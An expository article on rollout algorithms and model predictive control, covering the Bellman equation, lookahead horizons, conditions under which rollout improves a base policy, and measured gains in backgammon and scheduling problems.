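# Rollout, model predictive control and the lookahead horizon as a limit on computation

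## What problem do rollout and model predictive control try to solve?

Rollout and model predictive control are methods for making a series of decisions when each decision affects the situation in which the next is made, and when finding the best series exactly would take too much computation. Examples include reordering a warehouse's stock every week and adjusting a refinery's valves every minute. With either method, the decision-maker compares possible futures from the current situation, carries out only the first decision of the best one, and then repeats the comparison from the resulting situation. The decision-maker can choose how far ahead to look, but each further step requires more computation.

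The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, places rollout and model predictive control in approximate dynamic programming, which deals with multistage problems that can be solved exactly in principle but require too much computation to solve that way in practice.

### States, controls and costs

The state x describes everything about the present situation that is relevant to the future. In each state, the decision-maker picks one of the available controls u, incurs a stage cost g(x,u), and moves to a new state. If the move is certain, the new state is given by a function f(x,u). If chance plays a part, the new state also depends on a random disturbance w and is given by f(x,u,w).

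*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A maintenance manager has a bus engine with either low or high mileage, and each period keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine yields 1, and the engine has a 50% chance of having high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine yields only 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacement costs 0.5 and guarantees low mileage next period. Rawat counts profits, but we can convert them to costs by subtracting each period's profit from 1, the highest possible. Keeping the engine then costs 0 at low mileage and 0.8 at high mileage, and replacing it costs 1.5.

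A policy μ is a rule that gives a control for every state, such as "keep at low mileage, replace at high". Its cost-to-go Jμ(x) is the total future cost of starting in state x and following the rule, or the expected total if there is randomness. J*(x) is the lowest cost-to-go that any policy can achieve from x, and a policy is optimal if it achieves this minimum from every state.

A problem has a finite horizon if it ends after N stages, and an infinite horizon if it never ends. A bus company won't run forever, but the infinite version of its problem is often easier to handle, because the best decision no longer depends on how many periods remain. However, an endless sum of costs may be infinite. One remedy is a discount factor α between 0 and 1, which multiplies costs once for every step of delay. If no stage cost exceeds c, the discounted total cannot exceed c/(1−α), which is 10c for α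 = 0.9, the value in Rawat's example. Economists usually interpret α as a measure of impatience, while engineers often use it only to keep the sums finite.

Bertsekas (2024) notes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that model predictive control usually does not discount future costs. The total cost then stays finite only if the policy brings the system to a state where it can stay at no cost, or makes it approach such a state fast enough. He calls a policy stable if its total cost is finite from every starting state. This definition, which he intends for undiscounted problems, is broader than the usual ones in control engineering.

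### The Bellman equation

The obvious way to find the best decisions is to list every possible sequence of them and compare the totals. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, objected that this demands far more information than anyone needs. A decision-maker who knows what to do in the current state has no use yet for the decisions that come later. Bellman built the theory on what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. For a problem without chance, the principle gives the equation that now bears his name:

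J*(x) = min over u of { g(x,u) + α J*(f(x,u)) }

In words, the lowest total cost from x is the cost of the present step plus the discounted lowest total cost from the next state, for the control that makes this sum smallest. With chance, the expected value takes the place of the certain one:

J*(x) = min over u of E{ g(x,u,w) + α J*(f(x,u,w)) }

where E stands for the average over the possible values of w, weighted by their probabilities. In both cases, any control that attains the minimum is an optimal choice in x. Someone who knew J* would therefore never have to plan more than one step ahead, because J* already sums up the whole of the future.

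In the engine problem, J* is 4.655 at low mileage and 5.690 at high mileage. At high mileage, keeping the engine costs 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.690 = 5.921 and replacing it costs 1.5 + 0.9 × 4.655 = 5.690, so the manager should replace it. At low mileage, keeping the engine costs nothing now and leads to either state with equal probability, so the total cost is 0.9 × (4.655 + 5.690) / 2 = 4.655.

J* appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it takes some kind of repeated correction. Value iteration starts from any guess at the cost-to-go, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the new guess and repeats. Starting from zero, the first round for the engine gives 0 at low mileage and 0.8 at high mileage, and the second gives 0.36 and 1.5. These are also the exact optimal costs of problems that last one and two periods. The best decision for a high-mileage engine depends on which problem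 the manager faces. With one period left, keeping the engine costs 0.8 and replacing it costs 1.5, so the manager should keep it. With two left, keeping it throughout costs 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52, so replacing it is slightly cheaper at 1.5. Rawat credits David Blackwell's 1965 work with the proof that every round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most α. With α = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to guarantee a hundredfold reduction.

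Policy iteration, which Rawat traces to Ronald Howard's work of 1960, corrects the policy directly. It computes the cost-to-go of the current policy, then chooses in every state the control that looks best if that cost-to-go applies from the next step on, and repeats with the new policy. Suppose the manager starts with "always keep", which costs 6.545 from low mileage and 8 from high. Replacing a high-mileage engine once and never again would cost 1.5 + 0.9 × 6.545 = 7.391, less than 8, so the new policy replaces at high mileage and is already optimal. Early forms of both procedures appear in Bellman's 1954 paper under the names "approximation in function space" and "approximation in policy space". Rollout amounts to a single round of policy iteration, carried out while the system is running.

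### The curse of dimensionality

Both procedures, in their exact form, need a number for every state. Two numbers are enough for the engine, but most systems need several variables to describe their state, and each variable multiplies the number of possible states. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, counted the states for variables that take 100 values each. Three variables give a million states, already too many for the fast memory of the computers of the time, and five give ten billion. Computers have far more memory now, but a rigid aircraft in flight has twelve such variables (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation), which give 10^24 states on the same grid. Each round of value iteration would have to solve a minimisation problem at every one of them. Bellman called this growth in the number of states the curse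 of dimensionality.

Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing a formula instead of the table. For five variables, a polynomial of degree ten has 3,003 coefficients, compared with ten billion table entries. They tested the idea on a problem with one state variable, and their printed values agreed with those from an ordinary grid to within 0.02. This test could not show how well a polynomial would fit in five dimensions. The later methods depend on the same step of replacing the exact J* with something easier to compute.

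### Approximation in value space

Bertsekas calls the general method approximation in value space. An approximation J̃ takes the place of J* on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and the decision-maker applies the control that attains the minimum. This is lookahead of one step. To make the decision depend less on J̃, one can optimise over the next ℓ steps and apply J̃ only after them. From the current state x₀, the task is then to choose the controls u₀, u₁ and so on, ℓ of them in all, that minimise

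g(x₀,u₀) + α g(x₁,u₁) + … + α^(ℓ−1) g(x_(ℓ−1),u_(ℓ−1)) + α^ℓ J̃(x_ℓ)

The decision-maker applies u₀, discards the other controls, observes the new state and solves the problem again from there. If chance is involved, the decision-maker minimises the expected value of the sum, and the later controls may depend on what has happened by then. Model predictive control normally has this form with α = 1. In rollout, J̃ is the cost-to-go of a policy that the decision-maker already has.

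In the engine example, a longer lookahead ℓ can make up for a J̃ that carries no information. Suppose J̃ is zero everywhere. A manager who looks one step ahead compares a cost of 0.8 for keeping a high-mileage engine with 1.5 for replacing it, and keeps it. The comparison is the same every period, so the manager never replaces the engine and pays 8 in total. A manager who looks two steps ahead compares 1.52 with 1.5, replaces the engine and pays 5.690, which is optimal. The margin is narrow, and two steps are enough here only because the problem is so small.

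The word "horizon" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The horizon of the problem is the number of stages whose costs count, and it is part of the decision-maker's objective. The lookahead horizon ℓ is the number of stages the decision-maker optimises over before using J̃ to approximate the cost of the rest, and it reflects how much computation is available. The manager who looks two steps ahead still cares about the costs of every later period and will incur them. The two horizons coincide only when ℓ reaches the end of a finite problem, and then no approximation is needed.

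Lookahead also changes when the computation takes place. Value iteration on a table does all its work beforehand, or off-line, and the controller then only looks up the answer. Lookahead shifts much of the work on-line, to the moment of decision. It deals only with the current state and the states within ℓ steps of it, so it doesn't need a table of the aircraft's 10^24 states. However, the optimisation must finish before the next decision is due. J̃ is still usually prepared off-line, and can be anything from a crude formula to a neural network trained on large amounts of data. Bertsekas stresses that designers can often develop the off-line and on-line parts independently. He calls them off-line training and on-line play, terms he takes from game programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which trains a network in advance to evaluate chess positions and searches many moves ahead during the game.

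Chess was also one of the places where the idea began. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that there are about 10^43 possible positions, too many for a table of correct moves, and some 10^120 possible games, too many to search. He proposed searching all variations to a fixed depth, scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on, with corrections for mobility and weak pawns), and playing the first move of the best variation. Bellman developed the general theory over the following years. According to Bertsekas, planning over a moving window was part of the folklore of control theory and operations research by the 1960s and 1970s. In the same period, Charles Cutler at Shell and Jacques Richalet in France brought it to refineries and other process plants, and the name "model predictive control" comes from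 that industry.

### A system with one number

For most systems J* is out of reach, which makes it hard to tell how much an approximation loses. Bertsekas therefore explains the theory on systems with a single state variable, a linear rule of motion and quadratic costs, where the exact answer is available for comparison. A convenient member of this family has the rule and the stage cost

x' = 2x + u,  g(x,u) = x² + u²

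where x' is the next state. There is no discounting and no chance. Left alone, the state doubles at every step. The aim is to bring it towards zero without spending too much on control.

If the starting state is twice as large, doubling every control doubles every later state as well, and all the costs become four times as large. The optimal cost-to-go must therefore have the form Kx² for some number K, and the search for a whole function becomes a search for K. Putting Kx² into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives

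x² + u² + K(2x + u)² = (1+K)u² + 4Kxu + (1+4K)x²

This is a quadratic in u with its lowest point at u = −2Kx/(1+K), where its value is x² times 4K/(1+K) + 1. The Bellman equation has thus become

K = F(K) = 4K/(1+K) + 1

an instance of what control theorists call the Riccati equation. Multiplying out gives K² − 4K − 1 = 0, and the only positive solution is K* = 2 + √5, about 4.236. The optimal policy is u = −1.618x, which cuts the state to about 38 per cent of its size at each step. Value iteration here means applying F over and over. From K = 0 it produces 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 4.231, and closes in on K* from below.

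The cost of any other linear policy u = Lx is just as easy to find. Under such a policy the state changes by the factor 2 + L at every step, so each stage cost is (2+L)² times the one before. The first is (1+L²)x², and summing the geometric series gives a total of Kx² with

K = (1+L²)/(1−(2+L)²)

provided that 2 + L lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range the state never dies away, the total is infinite for every starting state except zero, and the policy is unstable. The choice L = −2 brings the state to zero in a single step and has K = 5, about 18 per cent above the optimum. With L = −1.5 the figure is 4.333, only 2 per cent above it. A timid policy with L = −1.1 is still stable, but the state shrinks by just a tenth at each step and K rises to 11.6.

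## How does rollout improve a policy, and when is improvement guaranteed?

Rollout starts from a policy that already works, however poorly, called the base policy, and produces one that works at least as well, called the rollout policy. The base policy could be the manager's rule of always keeping the engine, or the controller that shrinks the state by only a tenth at each step. Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Wu (1997), in *Rollout Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization*, set out the method for deterministic problems and proved conditions under which the rollout policy performs no worse than the base policy. They took the name from Gerald Tesauro's work on computer backgammon.

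### The algorithm

Suppose first that chance plays no part. In the current state x, the decision-maker

1. lists the available controls;
2. works out the next state f(x,u) for each control u, and simulates the base policy from there to the end of the problem;
3. adds the stage cost g(x,u) to the discounted cost of the simulated future;
4. applies the control with the lowest total, and starts again from the state it leads to.

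The total in step 3 is known as the Q-factor of the control. If μ is the base policy, it equals

Qμ(x,u) = g(x,u) + α Jμ(f(x,u))

If chance plays a part, the decision-maker runs many simulations for each control and averages their costs. For the manager whose base policy is "always keep" and whose engine now has high mileage, keeping the engine costs exactly 8. Replacing it costs a total of 7.98 if the new engine stays at low mileage for one period, 7.33 if it does so for two and 6.75 if it does so for three. Over many simulations the average approaches 7.391, so the manager replaces the engine.

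Each of these simulated futures contains only one replacement, because the base policy never makes another. But the manager will repeat the comparison the next time the mileage is high and replace the engine again. The actual cost of the rollout policy is therefore 5.690, well below the 7.391 estimated from the simulations.

Two changes to the basic algorithm are common. The decision-maker can optimise over the first ℓ steps instead of only one, and simulate the base policy from every state that these steps can reach. With q controls per step, this takes up to q^ℓ simulations in place of q. The decision-maker can also stop each simulation after m steps and add a terminal cost J̃ for the rest, which gives truncated rollout. With both changes, and without chance, the quantity to minimise is

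[g(x₀,u₀) + … + α^(ℓ−1) g(x_(ℓ−1),u_(ℓ−1))] + [α^ℓ g(x_ℓ,μ(x_ℓ)) + … + α^(ℓ+m−1) g(x_(ℓ+m−1),μ(x_(ℓ+m−1)))] + α^(ℓ+m) J̃(x_(ℓ+m))

The first bracket contains the optimised steps and the second contains the simulated steps. Basic rollout has ℓ = 1 and simulates to the end of the problem, so it needs no J̃.

### Why the rollout policy is never worse

A single departure from the base policy can't raise the total cost if the decision-maker knows the Q-factors exactly, because the base policy's own control is among the options. By induction, the same is true of every later departure.

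Let the problem have a finite number of stages. Write Jμ,n(x) for the cost of the base policy μ from state x with n stages left, and Jμ',n(x) for the cost of the rollout policy μ'. With no stages left, both equal the same final cost. Now suppose that the rollout policy is no worse than the base policy from every state with n−1 stages left. Then

Jμ',n(x) = E{ g(x,μ'(x),w) + Jμ',n−1(f(x,μ'(x),w)) }
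≤ E{ g(x,μ'(x),w) + Jμ,n−1(f(x,μ'(x),w)) }
= min over u of E{ g(x,u,w) + Jμ,n−1(f(x,u,w)) }
≤ E{ g(x,μ(x),w) + Jμ,n−1(f(x,μ(x),w)) }
= Jμ,n(x)

The first inequality follows from the assumption about n−1 stages. The equality after it follows from the definition of rollout, which picks the control that attains this minimum. The second inequality holds because μ(x) is one of the controls in the minimisation. So the rollout policy is also no worse with n stages left and, by induction, with any number of stages left.

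For a discounted problem that never ends, the argument shows that using rollout for n steps and then the base policy is no worse than using the base policy throughout. This holds for every n, and discounting makes everything after step n negligible as n grows, so using rollout throughout is also no worse. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2021) extends the result to undiscounted problems whose stage costs are never negative, with states, controls and dynamics of any kind, provided the system is deterministic. One consequence, which Bertsekas points out for linear systems, is that rollout from a stable policy gives another stable policy.

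The proof shows only that the rollout policy is no worse than the base policy, so the two may have the same cost from a given state. But if they have the same cost from every state of a finite or discounted problem, Jμ satisfies the Bellman equation, and the base policy was already optimal.

The minimisation in the proof is also the improvement step of policy iteration. Policy iteration performs it in every state, while rollout performs it only in the states the system visits. In those states, rollout chooses the same controls as a full round of policy iteration would, so the guarantee carries over. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* shows that the guarantee still holds if the base policy's cost is known only on a set of states that the base policy never leaves, such as the states on a recorded trajectory.

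### Breaking through a tree

*Rollout Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2010) uses a search problem to show what the extra computation achieves. In a binary tree with N stages, each node has two arcs leading to the next stage, and each arc is either free or blocked. The task is to get from the root to any node of the last stage along free arcs.

A greedy search checks only the two arcs leaving the current node. It takes the free one, or chooses by a fixed rule if both are free. It needs O(N) operations and fails as soon as it reaches a node with two blocked arcs. Exact dynamic programming works backwards from the last stage and marks every node from which a free path exists. It finds a free path whenever there is one, but its work grows exponentially with N, up to O(N·2^N).

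At each node where both arcs are free, rollout with greedy search as its base runs a greedy search from the far end of each arc. If either search succeeds, the problem is solved. If neither does, rollout moves where greedy search would have moved and repeats the process from there. It runs at most 2N greedy searches, so its work is O(N²).

If each arc is free with probability p, independently of the others, rollout does about N times as much work as greedy search, and its chance of finding a free path is greater by a factor proportional to N. For p = 1/2 and N = 20, greedy search succeeds with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, because it must find at least one free arc at each of 20 nodes. Rollout succeeds in about 1.9% of trees, almost six times as many. A free path exists in about 15% of trees, so rollout misses seven out of eight trees that have a solution. Dynamic programming finds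 them all but may have to examine some two million arcs, whereas rollout examines a few hundred at most.

### When the base is a heuristic

The proof assumed that the base is a policy, which always chooses the same control in the same state. Many practical methods for routing or scheduling are instead heuristics that build a complete plan from a given starting point, and may build a quite different plan if restarted halfway through. This matters because rollout restarts the heuristic at every step.

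Suppose that all costs are incurred at the end, and let H(i) be the cost of the plan that the heuristic builds from state i. From the starting state s, the heuristic builds a plan that goes through state a, and H(s) = 10. But when it starts from a, it doesn't find the good continuation, and H(a) = 20. The only alternative to a is state b, where H(b) = 15. Rollout compares H(a) with H(b) and moves to b. Unless it finds something better later, it ends up with a cost of 15, compared with 10 for the heuristic alone.

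Bertsekas and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call sequential consistency. A heuristic is sequentially consistent if, whenever it builds the path (i, i₁, i₂, …) from i, it builds the path (i₁, i₂, …) from i₁. Restarting it partway along a path doesn't change the rest of the path, so it behaves like a policy. Greedy methods usually meet the condition. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule plans a tour by always going next to the closest unvisited city. Ties need care, but *A Nonmyopic Approach to Cost-Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which applies rollout to the choice of expensive experiments, notes that breaking them the same way every time is enough.

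To prove improvement, suppose rollout is in state i, and let i₁ be the next state on the heuristic's path from i. Consistency gives H(i) = H(i₁). Rollout moves to the state with the lowest H among those it compares, and i₁ is one of them, so the new state's H is at most H(i₁). H therefore never rises along the rollout path, and the final cost is at most the heuristic's cost from the start.

Ties can also keep rollout from ever finishing. Suppose the states form a circle, each with an exit to the same destination, and the heuristic always leaves at once. Leaving now and leaving after one more step have the same cost, so if rollout always chooses the extra step, it circles for ever. Making rollout follow the heuristic's path whenever there is a tie prevents this.

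### A walk along a line

Another example from the 1997 paper shows how much rollout can improve a senseless heuristic. A person starts at position 0 on a line and takes N steps, each one unit left or right. The cost depends only on the final position. Let N be 4, and let the costs of ending at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 be 9, 5, 6, 1 and 7.

The base heuristic goes right at every step, regardless of the costs, and ends at 4 with a cost of 9. Rollout first compares this with going left once and then right three times, which ends at 2 and costs 5, so it steps left. Next it compares ending at 2 with ending at 0, which costs 6, so it goes right from then on and ends at 2. In general, rollout replaces steps to the right with steps to the left as long as each replacement lowers the cost, and so finds the local minimum closest to N. It misses the lowest-cost position, −2, because the cost rises at 0.

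A slightly better heuristic compares going right for all the remaining steps with going left for all of them, and chooses the direction with the lower cost. At the start, going right costs 9 and going left costs 7, so it steps left. After that step, going right would end at 2, with a cost of 5, and going left would end at −4, with a cost of 7, so it switches to going right. This heuristic is not sequentially consistent, but the switch lowers the cost. Rollout with this heuristic lowers the cost further, to 1, by finding that a first step right followed by three steps left ends at −2. With this heuristic, rollout finds the lowest-cost reachable position for any costs and any N, because it never takes a step that rules out an end of the reachable range if that end has a lower cost than every other reachable position.

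The reason the guarantee still holds is that the heuristic meets a weaker condition, sequential improvement. This requires that from every state i at least one next state j has H(j) ≤ H(i). If moves themselves have costs c(i,j), the condition becomes

H(i) ≥ min over j of { c(i,j) + H(j) }

This condition is enough for the one-line proof, provided that rollout finishes. It also helps when the whole plan must meet a limit, such as a budget. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) shows that if the heuristic's first plan is feasible and a corresponding version of the condition holds, rollout's plan is also feasible and its cost is no higher than that of the first plan.

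Bertsekas gives an exact account of what happens without either condition. If all costs fall at the end, the cost of the rollout path equals H at the start plus the sum, over the states along the path, of

δ(i) = min over j of H(j) − H(i)

Sequential improvement means that no δ is positive. If some are positive, rollout can still improve on the base policy, as long as the negative ones outweigh them.

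### Using several base policies

The heuristic that looks both ways combines two simpler ones, "always right" and "always left", and chooses the one with the lower cost. Parallel rollout combines base policies in this way. With K base policies, the decision-maker simulates all of them after each possible control and uses the lowest of the K costs. This takes K times as much simulation as using one base policy, but the resulting policy is no worse than any of the K policies in any state. The guarantee holds because the control chosen by the best base policy for the current state leads to a state where the lowest of the K costs is at most that policy's own cost. The minimum over the K policies therefore has the sequential improvement property.

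Rollout can also use a weighted average of the K costs, but the guarantee doesn't extend to it. The different policies may lead to different next states, and possibly none of those states has a low average cost.

### Keeping the best plan so far

Either condition can be hard to check for a complicated heuristic. Bertsekas and colleagues proposed fortified rollout, which stores the lowest-cost complete plan found so far. At each step it runs the heuristic from every possible next state. If one of the new plans has a lower cost than the rest of the stored plan, it moves to the state that plan starts from and stores the new plan. Otherwise it takes the next step of the stored plan. In the example with states a and b, the stored plan has a cost of 10 and the new ones have costs of 20 and 15, so fortified rollout goes to a and continues with the stored plan. Its total cost can never exceed that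 of the heuristic's first plan, and the only extra requirement is enough memory for one plan.

Bertsekas and colleagues tested rollout on 5,000 randomly generated repair problems and found that plain rollout can do worse than the heuristic it starts from. In these problems, a workshop with a limited number of spare parts must decide which broken machines to repair now and how many parts to save for later breakdowns. One heuristic divides the parts between now and later in proportion to expected breakdowns. It recalculates the division after each decision, so its plan can change. Used alone, this heuristic had an average cost of 37.23. Plain rollout raised the average to 37.76, while fortified rollout lowered it to 36.04, against an optimum of 33.69. Plain rollout did improve most of the other heuristics.

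An even simpler safeguard is to let rollout finish and then choose the best plan it generated. This gave 35.83 in the same test. But it works only if the decision-maker can finish planning before carrying out the first step, which is often impossible in control.

### Approximate costs and sampling error

Lookahead with an arbitrary terminal cost J̃ is not guaranteed to improve a policy. The proof relied on Jμ being the true cost of a policy that the decision-maker could follow, but an arbitrary J̃ may be lower than the cost any policy can achieve. For example, if a manager who had been replacing engines at high mileage switched to one-step lookahead with J̃ = 0, the manager would stop replacing them and the cost would rise from 5.690 to 8.

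The missing property is again a form of sequential improvement, which requires J̃(x) to be at least as large as the minimum, over all controls, of the stage cost plus the discounted J̃ at the next state. If J̃ meets this condition in every state of a discounted problem, the lookahead policy's cost from x is at most J̃(x). The cost function of a base policy always meets the condition, but a J̃ given by a formula or a neural network usually doesn't, even if it is accurate on average.

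Truncated rollout lies in between, since it uses the base policy's true costs for m steps and J̃ only after them. Bertsekas (2019), in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that improvement then holds only within error bounds. A bound of this kind is easy to derive for discounted problems. If every Q-factor is wrong by at most η, the control that looks best is at most 2η worse than the base policy's control. This can happen at every step, so

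Jμ'(x) ≤ Jμ(x) + 2η/(1−α)

If J̃ differs from Jμ by at most ε, truncating the simulation after m steps gives η = α^(m+1) ε. With α = 0.9, the deterioration is at most 18ε with no simulation, about 2.2ε after 20 simulated steps and 0.09ε after 50, so a longer simulation reduces the dependence on J̃.

Sampling error has a similar effect. An average over n simulations typically differs from the true Q-factor by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. Choosing the control with the lowest estimate adds to the error, because it favours controls whose simulations happened to turn out well. Improvement can therefore be guaranteed only with some probability. *AlphaRank* (2024) analyses this for the problem of finding the best of several alternatives from noisy measurements. With few simulations, the probability that rollout improves on the base policy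 depends strongly on how good the base policy is, since a better one makes the truly best option more likely to have the best estimate. Rollout is thus less reliable when the base policy is poor and has the most room for improvement. By the bound above, if the errors are known to be below η, a decision-maker who departs from the base policy only for an estimated saving of more than 2η will never do worse than it.

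### Decisions with several parts

The comparison also takes far more computation if a control consists of many separate decisions. If ten robots can each make one of five moves, there are 5^10 joint controls, almost ten million, and rollout would have to simulate the base policy after every one of them. Bertsekas proposes optimising the moves one at a time. The first robot compares its five moves, assuming the others follow the base policy. The second does the same, given the move the first has chosen, and so on. This takes 50 comparisons. The improvement proof still works, with one inequality for each robot instead of one for all of them together.

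*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Routing and Pickup Problem* (2022) combines this scheme with truncation, so that each agent simulates the base policy for a fixed number of steps and then adds a terminal cost.

However, each robot must know what the robots before it have chosen. Bertsekas gives an example with two agents, each of which picks 0 or 1. The cost is 0 if they pick different numbers, 1 if both pick 0 and 2 if both pick 1. Under the base policy both pick 0. If each agent runs rollout separately and assumes that the other will stay at 0, both switch to 1 and the cost doubles. If the second agent knows that the first has switched, it stays at 0 and the cost is 0. Even with this information, optimising one agent at a time can get stuck at a base policy that the agents could improve only by changing together.

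### Repeating the improvement

Rollout turns one policy into a better one, so the result can be used as the base for another round. Bertsekas and colleagues point out that the rollout algorithm chooses each action based only on the current state, even if its base heuristic doesn't, so the second round starts from a proper policy. In a problem with N stages, N exact rounds lead to an optimal policy. The first round makes the last decision optimal in every state, the second makes the last two optimal, and so on.

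Computation limits how many times rollout can be repeated. With 10 controls and 40 stages, simulating the rollout policy once takes up to 400 simulations of the base policy, and simulating a rollout of that rollout takes up to 160,000. *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications* (2010), which uses rollout to choose doses in early cancer trials, found nested rollout impractical for this reason and looked for a compact representation of the successive policies instead. Two-step lookahead is also no worse than a consistent base heuristic, but Bertsekas and colleagues note that neither two-step lookahead nor a second round of rollout is always better than the other.

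Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation*, avoid the obstacle for tasks that always start from the same state, such as flying a drone repeatedly along the same route. During each run, rollout improves on the current policy and produces a complete trajectory of states and controls. A procedure called a generator then turns this trajectory into a new policy that takes little computation to simulate and serves as the base policy for the next run.

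The method works if the generator is consistent, meaning that the new policy exactly reproduces the trajectory when it starts from the same state. The new policy then has the same cost as the trajectory, which rollout ensures is no higher than the cost of the previous policy. In an example from Li and colleagues, the initial policy has a cost of 20, and rollout finds a trajectory with a cost of 15. An inconsistent generator produces a policy that takes the first step of this trajectory but chooses another control in the next state, and the improvement is lost.

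A neural network trained on a trajectory will normally reproduce it only approximately. Li and colleagues make the policy reproduce it exactly by using the network only for corrections. At each stage, the policy applies the recorded control plus a correction that depends on how far the actual state is from the recorded one. They subtract the network's output at zero distance, so the correction is always zero on the trajectory, regardless of how well the network was trained.

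In one of their tests, a simulated drone had to reach a goal among 12 to 24 obstacles in 40 stages, with a quarter of a second between decisions. The controller optimised the acceleration in one direction at a time and took 18 to 53 milliseconds per stage on average without parallel processors. Training each new policy took 5 to 9 seconds between runs. The costs fell substantially over 12 rounds in all three obstacle layouts. In another test, a simulated robot arm didn't reach its goal under the initial policy but reached it after four rounds.

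The guarantee holds only from the fixed starting state, so the new policy may be worse than the old one when started from other states. It also holds only for deterministic systems, because in a stochastic system a policy that reproduces one lucky trajectory may not have a lower expected cost.

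## How much has rollout improved real policies?

Rollout with exact costs never does worse than its base policy, but the proof doesn't give the size of the gain, so researchers have had to measure it. The first detailed measurements came from backgammon.

### Backgammon

A backgammon position's equity is its expected result in points. A win counts 1 point, or 2 or 3 if the loser is far behind, and a loss counts the same with a minus sign. Players estimate equity with a rollout, playing the position out many times with different dice. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, reported that a program that rolled out the position after each legal move won 75% of its games against the evaluation function it was built on.

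Two years later, Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested base players ranging from one that moved at random to TD-Gammon. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's neural network program, had learned by playing against itself and was a strong advanced player even without lookahead.

A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and good ones often differ by only 0.01 points. The result of a single game varies by a point or more, so separating two such moves takes 10,000 or more simulated games for each. Tesauro and Galperin saved time by no longer simulating a move once it was very unlikely to be best, or so close to the best that the choice hardly mattered. Even so, one move by the rollout player required about a million decisions by the base player. They ran the program on 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

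Three of the base players used simple linear formulas. Lin-1's only input was the number of checkers at each location. Lin-2 was the same formula with random noise added to weaken it, and Lin-3 had a few extra inputs related to the chance of being hit. Against TD-Gammon playing without lookahead, Lin-1 lost 0.52 points per game on its own and 0.01 with rollout. Rollout cut the loss from 0.65 to 0.02 for Lin-2, which on its own played about as well as a human beginner, and turned Lin-3's loss of 0.32 into a gain of 0.04. The rollout results have a standard error of about 0.02, so with rollout Lin-1 and Lin-2 were level with TD-Gammon and Lin-3 was probably slightly better.

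Playing 5,000 games at 10 seconds per move took about 350 hours on the whole machine, so Tesauro and Galperin also used a test set of about 800 positions. TD-Gammon had already estimated the equity of every legal move in these positions by extensive rollouts. A player's equity loss is the equity of the best move minus the equity of the move the player chooses, averaged over the positions.

| Base player | Length of simulation | Loss alone | Loss with rollout | Ratio | Seconds per move |
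|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | whole game | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 | not given |
| Lin-2 | whole game | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Lin-1 | whole game | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Lin-3 | whole game | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 11 steps, thorough | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 | 25 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 11 steps, faster | 0.0152 | 0.00433 | 3.5 | 9 |
| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 7 steps, thorough | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 | 65 |
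| TD-Gammon, 80 hidden units | 7 steps, faster | 0.0120 | 0.00269 | 4.5 | 18 |

(The times for the linear players come from the matches against TD-Gammon.)

The two neural networks were at least 100 times slower than the linear formulas, too slow to simulate whole games. Tesauro and Galperin instead used truncated rollout, stopping each simulation after 7 or 11 steps and using the network's estimate of the position reached. This made each simulation shorter. They also needed fewer simulations, because these estimates vary less than the results of finished games. Together, these savings made truncated rollout at least ten times faster than full rollout.

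Tesauro and Galperin estimate that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on this test, more than any of the truncated rollout players. However, they warn that the 80-unit result is suspect, because the same network produced the data used to grade it. If TD-Gammon misevaluates a certain type of position, the grades may contain the same error. The result for the smaller network is more reliable, though that network used the same inputs as TD-Gammon and may share some of its errors.

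The choice of base player still matters with rollout. Rollout removed more than half of the random player's loss, but the remaining 0.131 was over three times what Lin-1 lost without rollout. The base player also mattered when the time per move was about the same. The 10-unit network with short simulations lost 0.00433 at 9 seconds per move, while Lin-3 with full simulations lost 0.00749 at about 10 seconds.

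### Problems with a known optimum

Nobody knows the optimal policy for backgammon, so the test could only compare players with each other and with TD-Gammon's estimates. In smaller problems, researchers can compute the optimum and measure how much of the base policy's shortfall rollout makes up. *Rollout Algorithms for Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (Bertsekas and Castanon, 1998) does this for a quiz in which the contestant chooses the order of the questions. The contestant answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ and earns a reward vᵢ for doing so. The first wrong answer ends the quiz, but the contestant keeps the rewards won so far. The same model describes a machine that carries out risky jobs until one damages it.

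A greedy contestant always picks the question with the highest expected reward, pᵢvᵢ. The index rule picks the highest pᵢvᵢ/(1−pᵢ), which also accounts for the risk of ending the quiz. Suppose one question pays 2 with probability 0.9 and another pays 6 with probability 0.5. The greedy rule starts with the second and earns 0.5 × (6 + 0.9 × 2) = 3.9 on average. The index rule starts with the first and earns 0.9 × (2 + 0.5 × 6) = 4.5. With no other restrictions, the index rule is optimal, because swapping two neighbouring questions that are out of index order raises the expected reward.

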